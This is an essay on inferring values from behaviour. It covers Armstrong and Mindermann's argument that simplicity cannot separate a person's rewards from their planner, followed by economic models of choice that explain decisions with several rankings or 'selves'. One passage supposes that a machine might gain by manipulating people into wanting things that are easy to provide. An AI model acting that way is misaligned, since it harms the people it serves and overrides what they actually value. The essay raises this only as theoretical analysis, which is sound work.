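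Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise. They also put it in terms of probability. To judge how well a reward function R explains a policy, a Bayesian observer has to average over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p)

The last factor says how plausible each planner was before the observer saw any behaviour. Without it the left-hand side has no value.

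### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

When many hypotheses fit the data, a preference for simple ones usually decides between them. Countless rules fit the series 2, 4, 6, 8, for example, but few people hesitate to continue it with 10. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program in a given programming language that outputs a description of an object. A simplicity prior based on this measure roughly halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit in its shortest program. The degenerate pairs look contrived, so we might expect them to need longer programs than a sensible explanation does.

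They don't. Anyone who has a compatible pair can recover the policy by applying the planner to the reward function. This takes one short instruction, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Conversely, anyone who has the policy can turn it into a degenerate pair with a few short instructions. The program for the indifferent pair amounts to "whatever the reward, do this", followed by the policy and a zero. Writing K for complexity, and c₁ and c₂ for the lengths of these extra instructions, we get

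K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + c₁ ≤ K(any compatible pair) + c₁ + c₂

If a person's whole policy took a billion bits to describe and the extra instructions took a hundred, each degenerate pair would be at most a hundred bits longer than the simplest possible explanation. The flipped pair needs only two extra minus signs, and flipping it again restores the original, so neither description can be much longer than the other.

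A hundred bits can still matter, however. Under a prior that halves a hypothesis's probability with each extra bit, ten extra bits already make it about a thousand times less probable. An anonymous referee of Armstrong and Mindermann's 2018 NeurIPS submission complained that the constants in the proofs could be large and that the paper gave no upper bound on them. Anyone can also insert two minus signs that cancel into any scientific theory, and scientists are right to ignore such variants.

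This reply is weaker against the sign flip than it looks. Suppose the shortest program for the commuter's behaviour stores a number for each option and picks the option with the smallest number. We could read the numbers as penalties that the commuter avoids, or as rewards, in which case the commuter perversely seeks out the worst option. Both readings describe the same program, so its length is the same on both. Almost everyone would choose the first reading, but for some reason other than simplicity.

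The proofs also assume a "reasonable" programming language. One could invent a language in which the code for the sensible pair is a single 0 and the code for every other pair is enormously long. Changing the language alters complexities by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore require a language that can express the few operations in their proofs briefly. Ordinary languages can do this, since picking the largest number from a list takes only a short loop. They concede that defining a reasonable language in general is an unsolved problem. However, the invented language would not help an observer find the sensible pair, because its designer would have to know the pair already.

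Other measures of simplicity face similar trouble. Counting running time as well as length seems to penalize the greedy pair, which must work out what the policy prescribes once for every available action. But the indifferent pair avoids this repetition, and Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a way to speed up the other two standard pairs if the planner may read the program that computes the rewards. Limiting only the reward function's complexity would still allow the zero reward, and limiting only the planner's would still allow the greedy planner. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. That excludes the three standard pairs but not mixtures of them, such as one that treats a commuter as indifferent on dry mornings and greedy on wet ones.

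Machine-learning systems rarely use Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute in general. Instead, they use regularization, which penalizes complicated models during training. The AI researcher Rohin Shah, introducing Armstrong's earlier post on the problem, notes that the proof does not clearly apply to every such penalty, though he takes the proof as a sign that these penalties would fail too.

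### The part that remains a conjecture

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the explanation we would endorse is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, but no one has yet shown this. If it were instead the simplest, even by a few bits, a strict simplicity prior would rank it first.

Their main argument is that a sensible explanation has to specify where a person goes wrong and by how much. Under the habit explanation, the commuter loses 2 units on every dry morning and nothing on wet ones. Under the indifferent and greedy explanations, the commuter never makes a mistake, and under the anti-greedy one, the commuter loses 1 unit every morning. For a real person, the list of mistakes would be very long. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for various goods. A full explanation would have to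 give the size of this effect for each person and product, and say why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

They also argue that the behaviour doesn't contain this information. Psychologists have found that Americans and Indians explain the same actions in systematically different ways. The Allais paradox is a pair of choices between gambles that many people make in a way that violates the standard theory of rational choice. In a 1974 study of the paradox, participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of survey questions can also change what people report about their own values. A judgement about someone's biases therefore depends partly on who is judging, and a program that reproduced the judgement would need to include facts about the judge.

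An extremely complex explanation can still be the simplest one that generates the behaviour. For example, the shortest description of every move a chess program would ever make is probably close to the program's own code, in which one part scores positions and another searches ahead. Anyone who found that description would also have found the program's goal and how it falls short of it. A degenerate explanation would need the same code to produce the moves and would be slightly longer. If human behaviour also comes from aims and a flawed way of pursuing them, a sensible account of both could be the simplest explanation.

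The chess program keeps its rewards separate from its planning because its programmers wrote it that way. Brains may well have no such separation. The simplest description of a person might then have a dozen interacting parts, and someone would have to decide which to count as values and which as obstacles to them.

Armstrong and Mindermann's last piece of evidence is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer values from behaviour, without success. This is weak support, because people can easily overlook a short program. The referee who worried about the constants also objected that the draft didn't justify assuming that people's biases remain complex even when the policy is known. Armstrong and Mindermann's explanation convinced the referee, who advised them to make the simplicity argument the centre of the paper.

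The conjecture is plausible, but the case for the paper's conclusion doesn't depend entirely on it. An observer who relies on simplicity would need the sensible explanation to be the simplest, and would have no way of checking that it was, since the competing explanations predict exactly the same behaviour.

### The comparison with physics

Scientists often have several theories that fit all the data, and this rarely troubles them. Armstrong's *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains why values are different, using a contrasting example from physics. The example is a rival to general relativity in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts it will move. No observation could favour one theory over the other, so their relative probability never changes. This makes no practical difference, because an engineer who believed in the angels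 would make the same predictions and build the same satellites.

Two explanations of a person's behaviour can be impossible to tell apart, but a machine trying to satisfy the person's preferences might act very differently depending on which explanation it used. A reader of Armstrong's post gives the example of someone who drinks a lot of coffee and has never tried heroin. At least two accounts fit everything this person does. In the first, they drink coffee only because they can't wake up without it, so a helper should help them cut down. In the second, their mistake is avoiding heroin, since they would want it once they had tried it.

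One might object that physicists face the same difficulty whenever they ask what would have happened under other conditions. To answer, they divide their account of the world into laws and initial conditions, change the conditions and apply the laws again. Here too there is a degenerate division, with empty initial conditions and a single law that the actual history of the universe happens. This account fits all the data and implies that nothing would ever have turned out differently. If physicists can reject it on grounds of simplicity, perhaps we can reject the indifferent planner on the same grounds.

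I think the cases differ, because physicists can observe the same laws under many conditions. They can drop the same stone from ten heights, and a simple law that covers all ten drops is much shorter than a list of outcomes. A planner takes a whole reward function as its input, and we observe a given person with only one. Paying the commuter to cycle might supply another. That would be informative if money added a known amount to the reward and the planner handled it like any other reward, but both are assumptions about the person.

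The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we treat people, animals and some machines as having beliefs and goals because this helps us predict them. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* contrasts this with a "preference stance", which we adopt to work out what would satisfy someone. Successful prediction supports treating someone as having beliefs and goals, but it doesn't show how well we have worked out what would satisfy them.

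The difference matters most when the observer can also influence the person. Armstrong and Mindermann's policy covers what people would do after manipulation as well as before it. Suppose an advertiser wears someone down until they buy a product. The person may now want the product and be acting rationally, or their wants may be unchanged and the advertiser may have pushed them into acting against those wants. Both explanations predict the purchase. A machine that gave the first explanation even a small probability might calculate that it would gain by manipulating people into wanting things that are easy to provide.

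### What people assume about one another

People still judge one another's motives fairly well. Most of us would guess that the commuter likes the bus or is stuck in a habit, and nobody would guess that they hate the bus and are trying to make themselves miserable. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this but reply that their theorem also applies to human observers. If people's judgements about each other tend to agree, people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and were not learned from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative because they concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

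This reply explains why people agree, but it does not show that their shared judgements are correct. People may be able to safely assume that others resemble them, and each person may know their own wants through introspection. That would be a good reason to trust the assumptions, but an outside observer could not learn it from the commuter's mornings. Natural selection may have favoured ancestors who predicted their neighbours well, but selection for accurate prediction could not have favoured one explanation over another that makes the same predictions.

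Asking the commuter what they want does not remove the need for assumptions. Suppose they say, "I'd love to cycle, but I never get round to it." Under the habit explanation, this is a useful report. Under the greedy explanation, it is one more action, and R_π rewards the commuter for saying it. To use the answer as evidence, the observer has to assume that people usually know what they want and usually say so. This is a mild assumption that most of us make every day.

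People disagree about how many such assumptions an observer needs. In the discussion under Armstrong's earlier post, one reader argued that a few natural ones would be enough. That morning, the reader had used a knife to make a sandwich when they could have stabbed themselves. The reader said this observation alone was enough to rule out the explanations on which people are indifferent or want the opposite of what they do. They proposed scoring each pair of planner and reward function by how well the planner predicts behaviour and how well the reward function agrees with it, with a penalty for complexity.

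Armstrong agreed that rejecting any one explanation takes at most one bit of information. But there are a great many explanations, and he thought that an observer who kept excluding bad ones would end up writing out the right reward function by hand. A second reader worried about the assumption that people are good at getting what they want. If human activity is unintentionally making a terrible future more likely, a machine that relied on this assumption might infer that people want that future.

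The commuter example shows how a general assumption like this can go wrong. Suppose the observer assumes people usually choose what is best for them. The commuter makes a mistake on every dry morning under the habit explanation, and on every wet morning under the flipped version. If most mornings are dry, the flipped version involves fewer mistakes, and the observer would conclude that the commuter wants to cycle in the rain. The greedy explanation would beat both because it involves no mistakes. To arrive at the friend's explanation, the observer needs a more specific assumption, such as that people tend to dislike getting soaked. I agree with Armstrong here. A short list of assumptions can rule out the absurd explanations, but those that remain may still have different implications for what would help.

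The process that produces a choice might also provide information about values. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want to win his money, or she may be attracted to him and want to flatter him by letting him win. In this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites. If she wants the money, she is calling because her cards suggest she will probably win, and if she wants to flatter Bob, she is calling because his confident manner suggests she will probably lose. Her call is the same either way. Someone who could read her reasoning as a program might see whether she was using the cards or Bob's behaviour. But this works only if the variable labelled "probability of winning" really stands for that probability, and the variables in a brain have no labels.

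Researchers usually build the assumptions into their methods. Noisy rationality is an assumption about the planner, and setting the reward of an anchor action to zero is an assumption about the reward function. Some researchers start from noisy rationality and use data to correct it, which weakens the assumption without removing it. Others rely on people's judgements about which actions were mistakes.

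AI developers also write down principles for how their models should behave, as in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, and OpenAI's Model Spec, reorganized in October 2026. Under the Model Spec, models should serve what people value and treat people's instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of it. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense because it specifies how to infer what people want from something they do.

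## The view that the number of hidden motivations must be limited

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem depends on leaving the planner unspecified. Suppose instead that a person always takes the best option on the menu, but may have several motivations, each with its own ranking of the options. Even this apparently stricter assumption fits every possible record of choices if the number of motivations is unlimited. Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, found that much the same is usually true even when a theory states exactly how the motivations combine. The usual conclusion is that a theorist has to limit the number of motivations before looking at the choices.

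### Explaining choices with several rankings

Kalai and colleagues say that a list of rankings rationalizes someone's choices if, on every menu, the chosen option is the best according to at least one ranking on the list. They write r(c) for the smallest number of rankings that rationalizes the choice function c. If r(c) is 1, the choices satisfy IIA. They consider the explanation less meaningful as r(c) increases.

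N rankings are always enough for N options, just as three rankings, each with a different dish on top, can explain anything the diner orders. In fact, N − 1 are enough. Let b be any option that the person does not choose from the full menu, and let each of the other N − 1 options head one ranking, with b second. If the person chooses something other than b, the ranking headed by that option explains the choice. If they choose b, the menu can't be the full one, so some other option x is missing. The ranking headed by x then explains the choice, because b is second in it and so is the best option on the menu.

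The diner has three dishes, so two rankings can explain anything he might order. In one such pair, the first ranking puts steak first and chicken second, and the second puts frog's legs first and chicken second. The second ranking explains why he orders chicken when the kitchen has no frog's legs, although he never orders frog's legs when he can. Of the 24 possible choice functions on three dishes, 18 fit no single ranking, but all 24 fit some pair. So finding two motivations that fit his orders is no evidence that he has two.

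### Why most choice functions need nearly as many rankings as options

Kalai and colleagues also prove that, as N grows, the share of choice functions that fewer than N − 1 rankings can explain falls to zero. Suppose N − 2 rankings explain someone's choices. We can assume that each has a different option on top, because if two rankings share a top option, we can move that option to the bottom of one of them. The unaltered ranking still explains every choice of that option. The altered one still explains the other choices it explained before, because those came from menus without the option.

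That leaves two options, a and b, that are not at the top of any ranking. We can name them so that at most half of the rankings put a above b. Let T be the set of options at the top of those rankings. Suppose a menu contains a, b and all of T. A ranking that puts a above b can't explain a choice of a, because its top option is on the menu. A ranking that puts b above a can't explain it either, because b is on the menu. So the person never chooses a from such a menu.

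There are at least 2^((N−2)/2) such menus, since at least half of the remaining options lie outside T and each of them may be on the menu or off it. Someone who picked at random from every menu would avoid a on any one of them with a probability of at most 1 − 1/N. There are fewer than N²·2^N ways to choose a, b and T, so the share of choice functions that N − 2 rankings can explain is at most

N² · 2^N · (1 − 1/N)^(2^((N−2)/2))

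The last factor shrinks much faster than the other two grow. With 20 options, the bound is already below 0.2%.

This result is about random choice functions, and people do not choose at random, so it doesn't imply that a real person choosing among 20 options would need 19 rankings. It does imply that a small r(c) on a complete record of choices among many options would be very unlikely to arise by chance, so it would be good evidence of some pattern in the choices. It would not establish that the pattern consists of r(c) motivations.

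### Why the smallest number need not be the true number

Kalai and colleagues work out r(c) for several ways of choosing. The table compares each value with the number of rankings in an ordinary description of that way of choosing.

| Way of choosing | Rankings in the description | r(c) |
|---|---|---|
| By one ranking if frog's legs are on the menu, by another if not | 2 | 2 |
| The most moral option, unless it costs the chooser too much; then the most selfish one | 2 | Usually 2 |
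| The most moral option, if it is moral enough; otherwise the most selfish one | 2 | 1 |
| The best job candidate from whichever of J fields has the most candidates | 1 | J |
| The second-best option | 1 | log₂ N, rounded up |
| The median option | 1 | More than N − 6√N, at most N − √N + 1 |

The person in the third row has two motives, but a single ranking can explain their choices. We can list the options that are moral enough from most to least moral, followed by the rest from most to least selfish. Someone who always took the highest available option on this list would make the same choices, so an observer could not tell from the choices that the person had two motives.

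The recruiting officer in the fourth row illustrates the opposite problem. Bhardwaj and LiCalzi (2026) point out in *Choice via Dual Ownership* that the officer first narrows down the candidates but always uses the same ranking. With ten fields, the method would still require ten rankings.

In an example from Sen, a guest at a tea party always takes the second-largest slice of cake. Suppose there are four slices, A to D, from largest to smallest. Two rankings are enough to explain the guest's choices, for example B, A, D, C and C, D, A, B. The first explains why the guest takes B from the full plate, and the second explains why they take C when B is gone. But neither ranking orders the slices by size, and it's hard to imagine anyone having either preference.

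Doubling the number of slices adds one ranking. We have rankings that explain the choices within the larger half and within the smaller half, and we join these in pairs, with the larger half on top. The joined rankings explain every menu except those with exactly one of the larger slices. On those menus the guest takes the largest of the smaller slices, so one more ranking, which lists the smaller half first in order of size, explains those choices.

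Fewer rankings would not be enough. Let z be the smallest slice. No other slice x can be above z in every ranking, because the guest takes z when only x and z are left. Kalai and colleagues show that we can always rearrange the rankings so that larger slices come first among those above z. No two slices x and y can then be above z in exactly the same rankings. If they were, and x were the larger, x would be above y in all of those rankings, and no ranking would explain why the guest takes y from a plate of x, y and z. So the set of rankings that place a slice above z must be different for each of the N − 1 other slices, and must always leave out at least one ranking. With n rankings there are only 2ⁿ − 1 such sets, so N can be at most 2ⁿ.

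The guest would therefore need two rankings for four slices, three for eight and four for sixteen. Cutting the cake into more slices doesn't make the guest more conflicted, so these rankings can't be the guest's motives.

Even more rankings are needed to explain a voter who arranges the candidates from left to right and picks the middle one whenever the number standing is odd. With 10,000 candidates, the smallest number of rankings lies between 9,400 and 9,901, almost as many as a voter who chose at random would need. With 100 candidates, 91 rankings are enough. Each of the 91 candidates furthest to the right heads one ranking, and each of the nine furthest to the left comes second in at least ten. If one of those nine is the median, at most eight candidates on the menu are to its left, so at most eight are to its right. At least one of its ten rankings must then be headed by someone who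 isn't standing, and that ranking explains the choice because the median is the highest-ranked candidate still available.

Kalai and colleagues suggest a better explanation, that the voter has two opposing motives and tries to balance them. Their method can't represent this because it requires every choice to be the best option in at least one ranking, and a compromise may not be the best option under either motive.

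They call the approach crude and "context-free" because it uses only the choices themselves. They say that if we knew the guest cared about seeming greedy, we should add greediness to the description of the options, and explaining the choices by several rankings would be inappropriate even if r(c) were low. They give a similar example of a diner who habitually orders the second-cheapest wine, which makes sense if the diner thinks the cheapest is undrinkable. They also concede that their account of the restaurant is appealing partly because it is easy to say when each ranking applies, which r(c) does not measure. They defend the smallest number of rankings mainly for cases where the observer knows only the choices.

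### Why a fixed rule does not remove the problem

Kalai and colleagues place no restriction on which ranking applies to which menu, so their hypothesis can explain anything. Ambrus and Rozen's theorem covers theories that do specify how the motivations combine. In these theories, a person has several "selves", each with a utility function that gives every option a number, and an aggregation rule turns these numbers into a choice. Even if a researcher knows the whole rule, such a theory typically has no testable implications unless it limits the number of selves.

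The rules they consider can give a self different weights on different menus, although the rule itself never changes. A simple sum with fixed weights would be easy to refute, because each option would have the same total score whatever else was available, and the person's choices would satisfy IIA however many selves they had. When the weights depend on the menu, adding or removing an option can change how the others rank.

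Ambrus and Rozen measure how far someone departs from a single ranking by counting violations of IIA. *Predicting Choice with Set-Dependent Aggregation* (Rosenfeld, Oshiba and Singer, 2019) gives a version of the definition in which a menu violates IIA if the person chooses one of its options from some larger menu but chooses something else from the menu itself. The original definition adds a condition on the menu's size for counting. The diner violates IIA once, on the menu of steak and chicken.

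The main result is that the number of violations a rule is guaranteed to be able to explain grows linearly with the number of selves. An earlier version of the paper, *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* (Ambrus and Rozen, 2008), shows that, apart from exceptional cases, a scale-invariant rule needs at most five selves ("reasons") for every violation ("mistake"). A rule is scale-invariant if multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number doesn't change which option ranks highest.

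For example, suppose the diner has six selves, and each self's weight on a menu is the gap between its highest and lowest utility there, so a self counts for more when it has more at stake. We multiply each self's utility for an option by that self's weight and add the results to get the option's total. The diner chooses the option with the highest total. Rosenfeld and colleagues' own model covers a rule of this type.

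| Self | Chicken | Steak | Frog's legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

On the full menu, selves 1 to 5 each have a weight of 2, and together they give every dish a total of 10. Their totals are also equal when the menu is steak and frog's legs (7 each) or chicken and frog's legs (5 each). But when the menu is steak and chicken, selves 3 and 4 have less at stake, so their weights fall to 1, and the five selves together give chicken 9 and steak 7.

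Self 6 prefers steak to chicken and chicken to frog's legs, and it decides whenever the other selves cancel out. On the menu of steak and chicken, it adds only a quarter of a point to steak, too little to overcome chicken's lead of 2. The same rule therefore leads the diner to order chicken from the short menu and steak from the long one.

In this example, we need five selves to create one exception because there are five quantities to control: the lead on each of the three two-dish menus, and steak's and chicken's leads over frog's legs on the full menu. With five utility functions, we can usually set all five leads as we like.

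Rosenfeld and colleagues explain how to extend such a group to any number of options. The option the person chose from the violating menu takes the place of chicken, the rest of that menu takes the place of steak, and everything outside it takes the place of frog's legs. The group then favours the chosen option on that menu and on any smaller menu that contains the option, and cancels out on every other menu. If the person chooses a different option from one of those smaller menus, that menu is also a violation and can have its own group. Scale invariance lets us multiply all of a group's utilities by a large number without changing what the group favours, so one group can outweigh another.

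By this count, someone with ten violations needs at most 51 selves, five for each violation and one for everything else. A finite set of options can produce only finitely many violations, so a theorist who can add any number of selves can fit any choice function. Knowing the rule does not prevent this, because the theorist can choose utilities to suit it.

### What a limit can and cannot do

Unlike an unlimited hypothesis, one with a limit may exclude something. Whether it does depends on the limit and on the data.

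For example, someone might claim that a diner has at most two rankings. The diner orders steak from a menu of steak, chicken and pasta. When the restaurant adds frog's legs, the diner orders chicken, and when it also adds oysters, the diner orders pasta. Steak, chicken and pasta are on all three menus, so no ranking can explain more than one of these orders, and the claim is false. Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, states the general condition that if someone makes k different choices from k menus, and every chosen option was available each time, they must have at least k rankings or have made a mistake.

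K or fewer choices can't refute the hypothesis that at most K rankings explain them, because a separate ranking could explain each choice. Raising the limit therefore makes the hypothesis harder to falsify under Basu and Echenique's measure, which is based on sample size.

A limit can also be too high to exclude anything. With N options, a limit of N − 1 rankings excludes nothing. In Ambrus and Rozen's model of multiple selves, with three dishes, at most two menus can violate IIA. A limit of eleven selves therefore excludes nothing whenever the guarantee of five selves per violation applies.

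Their theorem gives only a lower bound on what a given number of selves can explain, so it doesn't imply that there is any record of choices ten selves would fail to explain. To show that a limit of ten excludes something, a researcher would have to find choices that no ten utility functions could produce under the chosen rule.

The theorist also has to fix the limit in advance. Someone who allows two rankings, then allows three after meeting a diner who needs three, could keep raising the limit to fit any choices. Kalai and colleagues' smallest number is not a limit because they compute it after seeing all the choices, and some number always fits. Alcantud, Cantone and colleagues (2022), in *Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots*, therefore call the model "non-testable" and interpret the number as a degree of rationality. An analyst could still use the smallest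 number from one set of choices as the limit for the next set, which might then refute it.

Researchers often have no clear basis for choosing a limit. Ambrus and Rozen conclude that they need reliable information on the number of selves, both for groups and for individuals. This is reasonable for a household, because we can count the people who live there. We can't count an individual's motives in the same way, and estimating the number from choices raises its own problems. A psychologist who assumes two motives may have good reasons, but they don't come from the theorem. A limit makes the hypothesis testable but no more likely to be true. If the person really has five motives, an explanation limited to two will be wrong.

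The argument that the number must be limited also doesn't apply to every model. With fixed weights, as we saw, any number of selves implies IIA. Alcantud and colleagues describe another exception, in which the observer records every option a person finds acceptable, not just the one they choose. Suppose a mother is willing to rent a film whenever at least one of her children likes no other available film better. If a film is acceptable on a long list, some child likes nothing else on the list better, and that remains true when other films are removed. So if she would accept a film from a list of three but reject it after one of the others is removed, no number of children can explain her behaviour. The model is testable because every child's preferences count on every menu, whereas in Kalai and colleagues' model a ranking may apply to one menu and not to another.

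A third possibility is to restrict what the motivations can be about. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that Ambrus and Rozen's results require utilities that can assign any number to any option. If utilities may depend only on, say, price and travel time, two flights that match on both must have the same utility for every self, and Ambrus and Rozen's construction can break down. The restriction must be strict enough, though, because Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove that with enough utility functions of a sufficiently flexible kind, a model can again reproduce any choice function.

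A theorist therefore has to restrict something. Limiting the number of motivations is one way to do so, and it is the natural one when a theory allows the menu to determine how much each motivation counts and does not specify what the motivations are.

Testing a limit can be difficult in practice. Demuynck (2010), in *The computational complexity of boundedly rational choice behavior*, proves that deciding whether K rankings can explain a set of choices is NP-complete for every K of two or more. We can quickly check whether given rankings explain the choices, but no known method always determines quickly whether such rankings exist. This difficulty doesn't arise with a single ranking. Demuynck formulates the question as an integer program, a standard type of problem that good software can solve for moderate amounts of data. Recording choices from every possible menu is impractical anyway,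 since 15 options make more than 32,000 menus.

### Why a limit does not identify the motivations

Suppose the limit is right and the diner really has two rankings. The first puts steak above chicken and chicken above frog's legs, and the second puts chicken above steak and steak above frog's legs. If we move steak to the bottom of the second ranking, the new pair still explains every choice the original pair could explain. The only choice the second ranking no longer explains is steak over frog's legs, and the first ranking still explains that. So no set of choices could show that the diner prefers steak to frog's legs in both moods.

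Liang proves that this trick nearly always works. Whenever the best option in one ranking isn't last in another, we can move it to the bottom of that other ranking and explain at least as much as before. So two rankings can be identified only if the best option in each is last in the other, and Liang shows that some set of choices does identify them in that case. Three or more rankings can never be identified, because the last option in each would have to be the best option in all the others.

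Knowing the aggregation rule doesn't solve this either. Under the weighting rule used above, two selves can replace the six in the table. The first gives chicken 2 and every other dish 0. The second gives steak 1, chicken 0 and frog's legs −9. When frog's legs are on the menu, the second self has much more at stake, so its mild preference for steak prevails. The two selves make the same choice as the six from every menu. But the pair suggests that the diner can't stand frog's legs, while selves 2 and 3 in the table like them at least as much as any other dish.

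Bhardwaj and LiCalzi fix the number at two and add a rule for which ranking decides. In one version, a child chooses from small menus and a parent from larger ones, and once a menu is large enough for the parent to choose, adding options never returns control to the child. They prove that choices fit this description exactly when a violation of IIA occurs at most once as a menu grows. Suppose the family chooses ice cream over fruit, then fruit when cake is added, and then ice cream again when yoghurt is added. Each reversal requires a change of chooser, so control would have to pass to the parent and back, which the rule forbids. Without the rule, two rankings would explain all three choices.

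The rule therefore makes the hypothesis easier to refute. Bhardwaj and LiCalzi still don't expect a unique explanation, and they describe what all the possible explanations have in common. Several explanations can also fit the same choices when a person applies two criteria in a fixed order. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) lists 12 different pairs of criteria that fit one set of example data.

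What we can learn about each motivation depends on which rule we assume. Suppose the diner takes chicken over steak, and either of them over frog's legs, but takes steak when all three are available. Under another of Bhardwaj and LiCalzi's rules, one ranking decides every choice between two options, so it must be chicken, steak, frog's legs. The other ranking has steak on top, and we can't tell how it orders the rest. Under Luce and Raiffa's rule, one ranking applies whenever frog's legs are on the menu, so it must be steak, chicken, frog's legs. All we know about the other is that it puts chicken above steak. Both rules explain the same choices with two motivations, but an analyst who assumed the first would be sure that one of them ranks chicken first, steak second and frog's legs last, while an analyst who assumed the second couldn't tell whether either does.

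## The view that the rule for combining motivations matters more than their number

Some economists let a person have any number of motivations but restrict how they combine. If the rule is strict enough, some choices contradict it no matter how many motivations the theorist adds. In *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice*, Manzini and Mariotti (2007) studied an influential rule of this kind, in which people narrow down a menu in steps. For instance, a cautious investor might first discard the portfolios that are too risky compared with others on offer, then pick the remaining one with the highest expected return.

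### Eliminating options in a fixed order

At each step, the person applies one rationale and drops every option it ranks below another option still on the menu. The same rationales apply in the same order to every menu, and one option remains at the end. Manzini and Mariotti call the version with two rationales a rational shortlist method. Their rationales may leave some pairs of options unranked, whereas Kalai and colleagues' rationales rank all the options.

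They give the example of a driver with three routes to work, A, B and C, one of which is sometimes closed. The driver compares routes first by traffic and then by length. B has less traffic than C, but the driver can't compare traffic for the other pairs. C is the shortest route and B the longest. When only two routes are open, the driver takes A over B because it is shorter, B over C because it has less traffic, and C over A because it is shorter. These choices form a cycle, so no single ranking fits them. When all three routes are open, the driver rules out C because it has more traffic than B, then takes A because it is shorter than B.

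Experimenters often find such circles. In a 1991 study that Manzini and Mariotti cite, 64% of participants had at least one circle among three options. They also cite an experiment in which every gray jay preferred one raisin 28 cm inside a tube to two raisins at 42 cm, and two at 42 cm to three at 56 cm, but none preferred the single raisin to the three.

A jay that took the three raisins over the one could be following what the psychologist Amos Tversky called a lexicographic semiorder, a list of numerical criteria applied in order, where differences up to a fixed threshold don't count. The jay might choose the option with more raisins unless the difference is only one, in which case it chooses the nearer option. Manzini and Mariotti (2009), in *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, extend Tversky's idea from pairs to larger menus. They argue that the threshold makes ordered criteria more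 realistic, since few house buyers who care most about price would give up a much better neighbourhood to save a few dollars.

### What two ordered rationales rule out

Two ordered rationales can explain a complete record of choices exactly when the record meets two conditions, which Manzini and Mariotti call Expansion and Weak WARP.

Expansion requires that if a person chooses the same option from two menus, they also choose it from the combined menu. A driver who applies two rationales in order meets this requirement. Suppose the driver picks route A from both menus. Nothing on either menu ranks above A in the first rationale, so A survives the first step on the combined menu. Any other route that survives this step would also have survived it on its original menu, where it had fewer rivals. That route can't rank above A in the second rationale, or the driver would not have picked A from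 that menu.

Weak WARP relaxes Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP), which is equivalent to IIA when there are finitely many options. Suppose someone chooses steak over fish when those are the only options, and also chooses steak from a large menu that includes fish and many pizzas. Under Weak WARP, they won't choose fish from a menu of steak, fish and a few of those pizzas. Nothing on the large menu ranks above steak in the first rationale, so nothing on the smaller menu does either. Steak also ranks above fish in whichever rationale decides between them, so fish can't be chosen.

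If a record meets both conditions, we can construct the two rationales from it. The first puts option A above option B if the person never chooses B when A is available. The second puts A above B if the person chooses A when offered only those two. Manzini and Mariotti prove that these rationales reproduce every choice in the record.

Adding a third rationale allows more patterns of choice. In an example from an earlier version of the paper, *Rationalizing Boundedly Rational Choice* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2004), three ordered rationales explain choices that break Weak WARP. In terms of food, someone chooses steak over fish, then fish when pizza is added, then steak again when salad is added as well. The first rationale puts salad above pizza. The second puts pizza above steak, fish above pizza and steak above salad. The third puts steak and salad above fish. Pizza eliminates steak at the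 second step unless salad has already eliminated pizza at the first, in which case steak reaches the third step and beats fish.

The number of rationales still makes some difference. In 2007, Manzini and Mariotti could characterize only the cases of two and three rationales. Two years later, they gave a condition for any number of rationales when the set of options is finite, and an algorithm for constructing the rationales.

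### Why the winner of every pair must win the whole menu

However many ordered rationales a person has, if they choose an option over each of the others in pairs, they must also choose it from the whole menu.

Let x be the option that wins against every other option in a pairwise choice, and let y be any other option. When only x and y are available, both survive until the first rationale that ranks them, which decides the choice. Since x is chosen, that rationale must rank x above y.

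Suppose that x drops out of the whole menu at some step. Then some option y that is still available must rank above x in that step's rationale. But the first rationale to rank the two puts x above y, so it must belong to an earlier step. Since x was still available at that earlier step, y must have dropped out by the end of it, which contradicts y being available later. So x never drops out, and because the procedure leaves only one option, the person chooses x.

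The diner orders chicken over steak, but switches to steak when frog's legs are added to the menu. Suppose he also orders chicken when the menu offers only chicken and frog's legs. Chicken then wins both of its pairs, so under any number of ordered rationales he would have to order chicken from the full menu, but he orders steak. Two rankings can explain his orders if, as Kalai and colleagues allow, the ranking he uses can depend on the menu.

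Manzini and Mariotti show that two rationales applied in order are enough, but only if the diner would order frog's legs over chicken. The first rationale ranks frog's legs above chicken and steak above frog's legs, and the second ranks chicken above steak. On the full menu, the first rationale eliminates both chicken and frog's legs, leaving steak.

Ordered rationales can explain 12 of the 24 possible choice functions on three dishes. Six of these satisfy IIA, and in the other six the choices from pairs form a cycle. Manzini and Mariotti prove more generally that people who follow ordered rationales violate IIA only if some of their choices from pairs form a cycle. A researcher can therefore refute every explanation of this kind by finding someone who violates IIA without such a cycle.

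Sen's guest takes the second-largest slice of cake. With three slices of different sizes, the guest takes the smaller slice from each pair, so the smallest slice wins both of its pairs. But when all three are on the plate, the guest takes the middle one. Ordered elimination can't produce this pattern of choices, though the guest's motive is sensible.

### Why this does not contradict the case for a limit

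Ordered rationales have testable implications without any limit on their number, while the multi-self theories that Ambrus and Rozen studied typically have them only if the number of selves is limited. These results are compatible because they concern different classes of rule.

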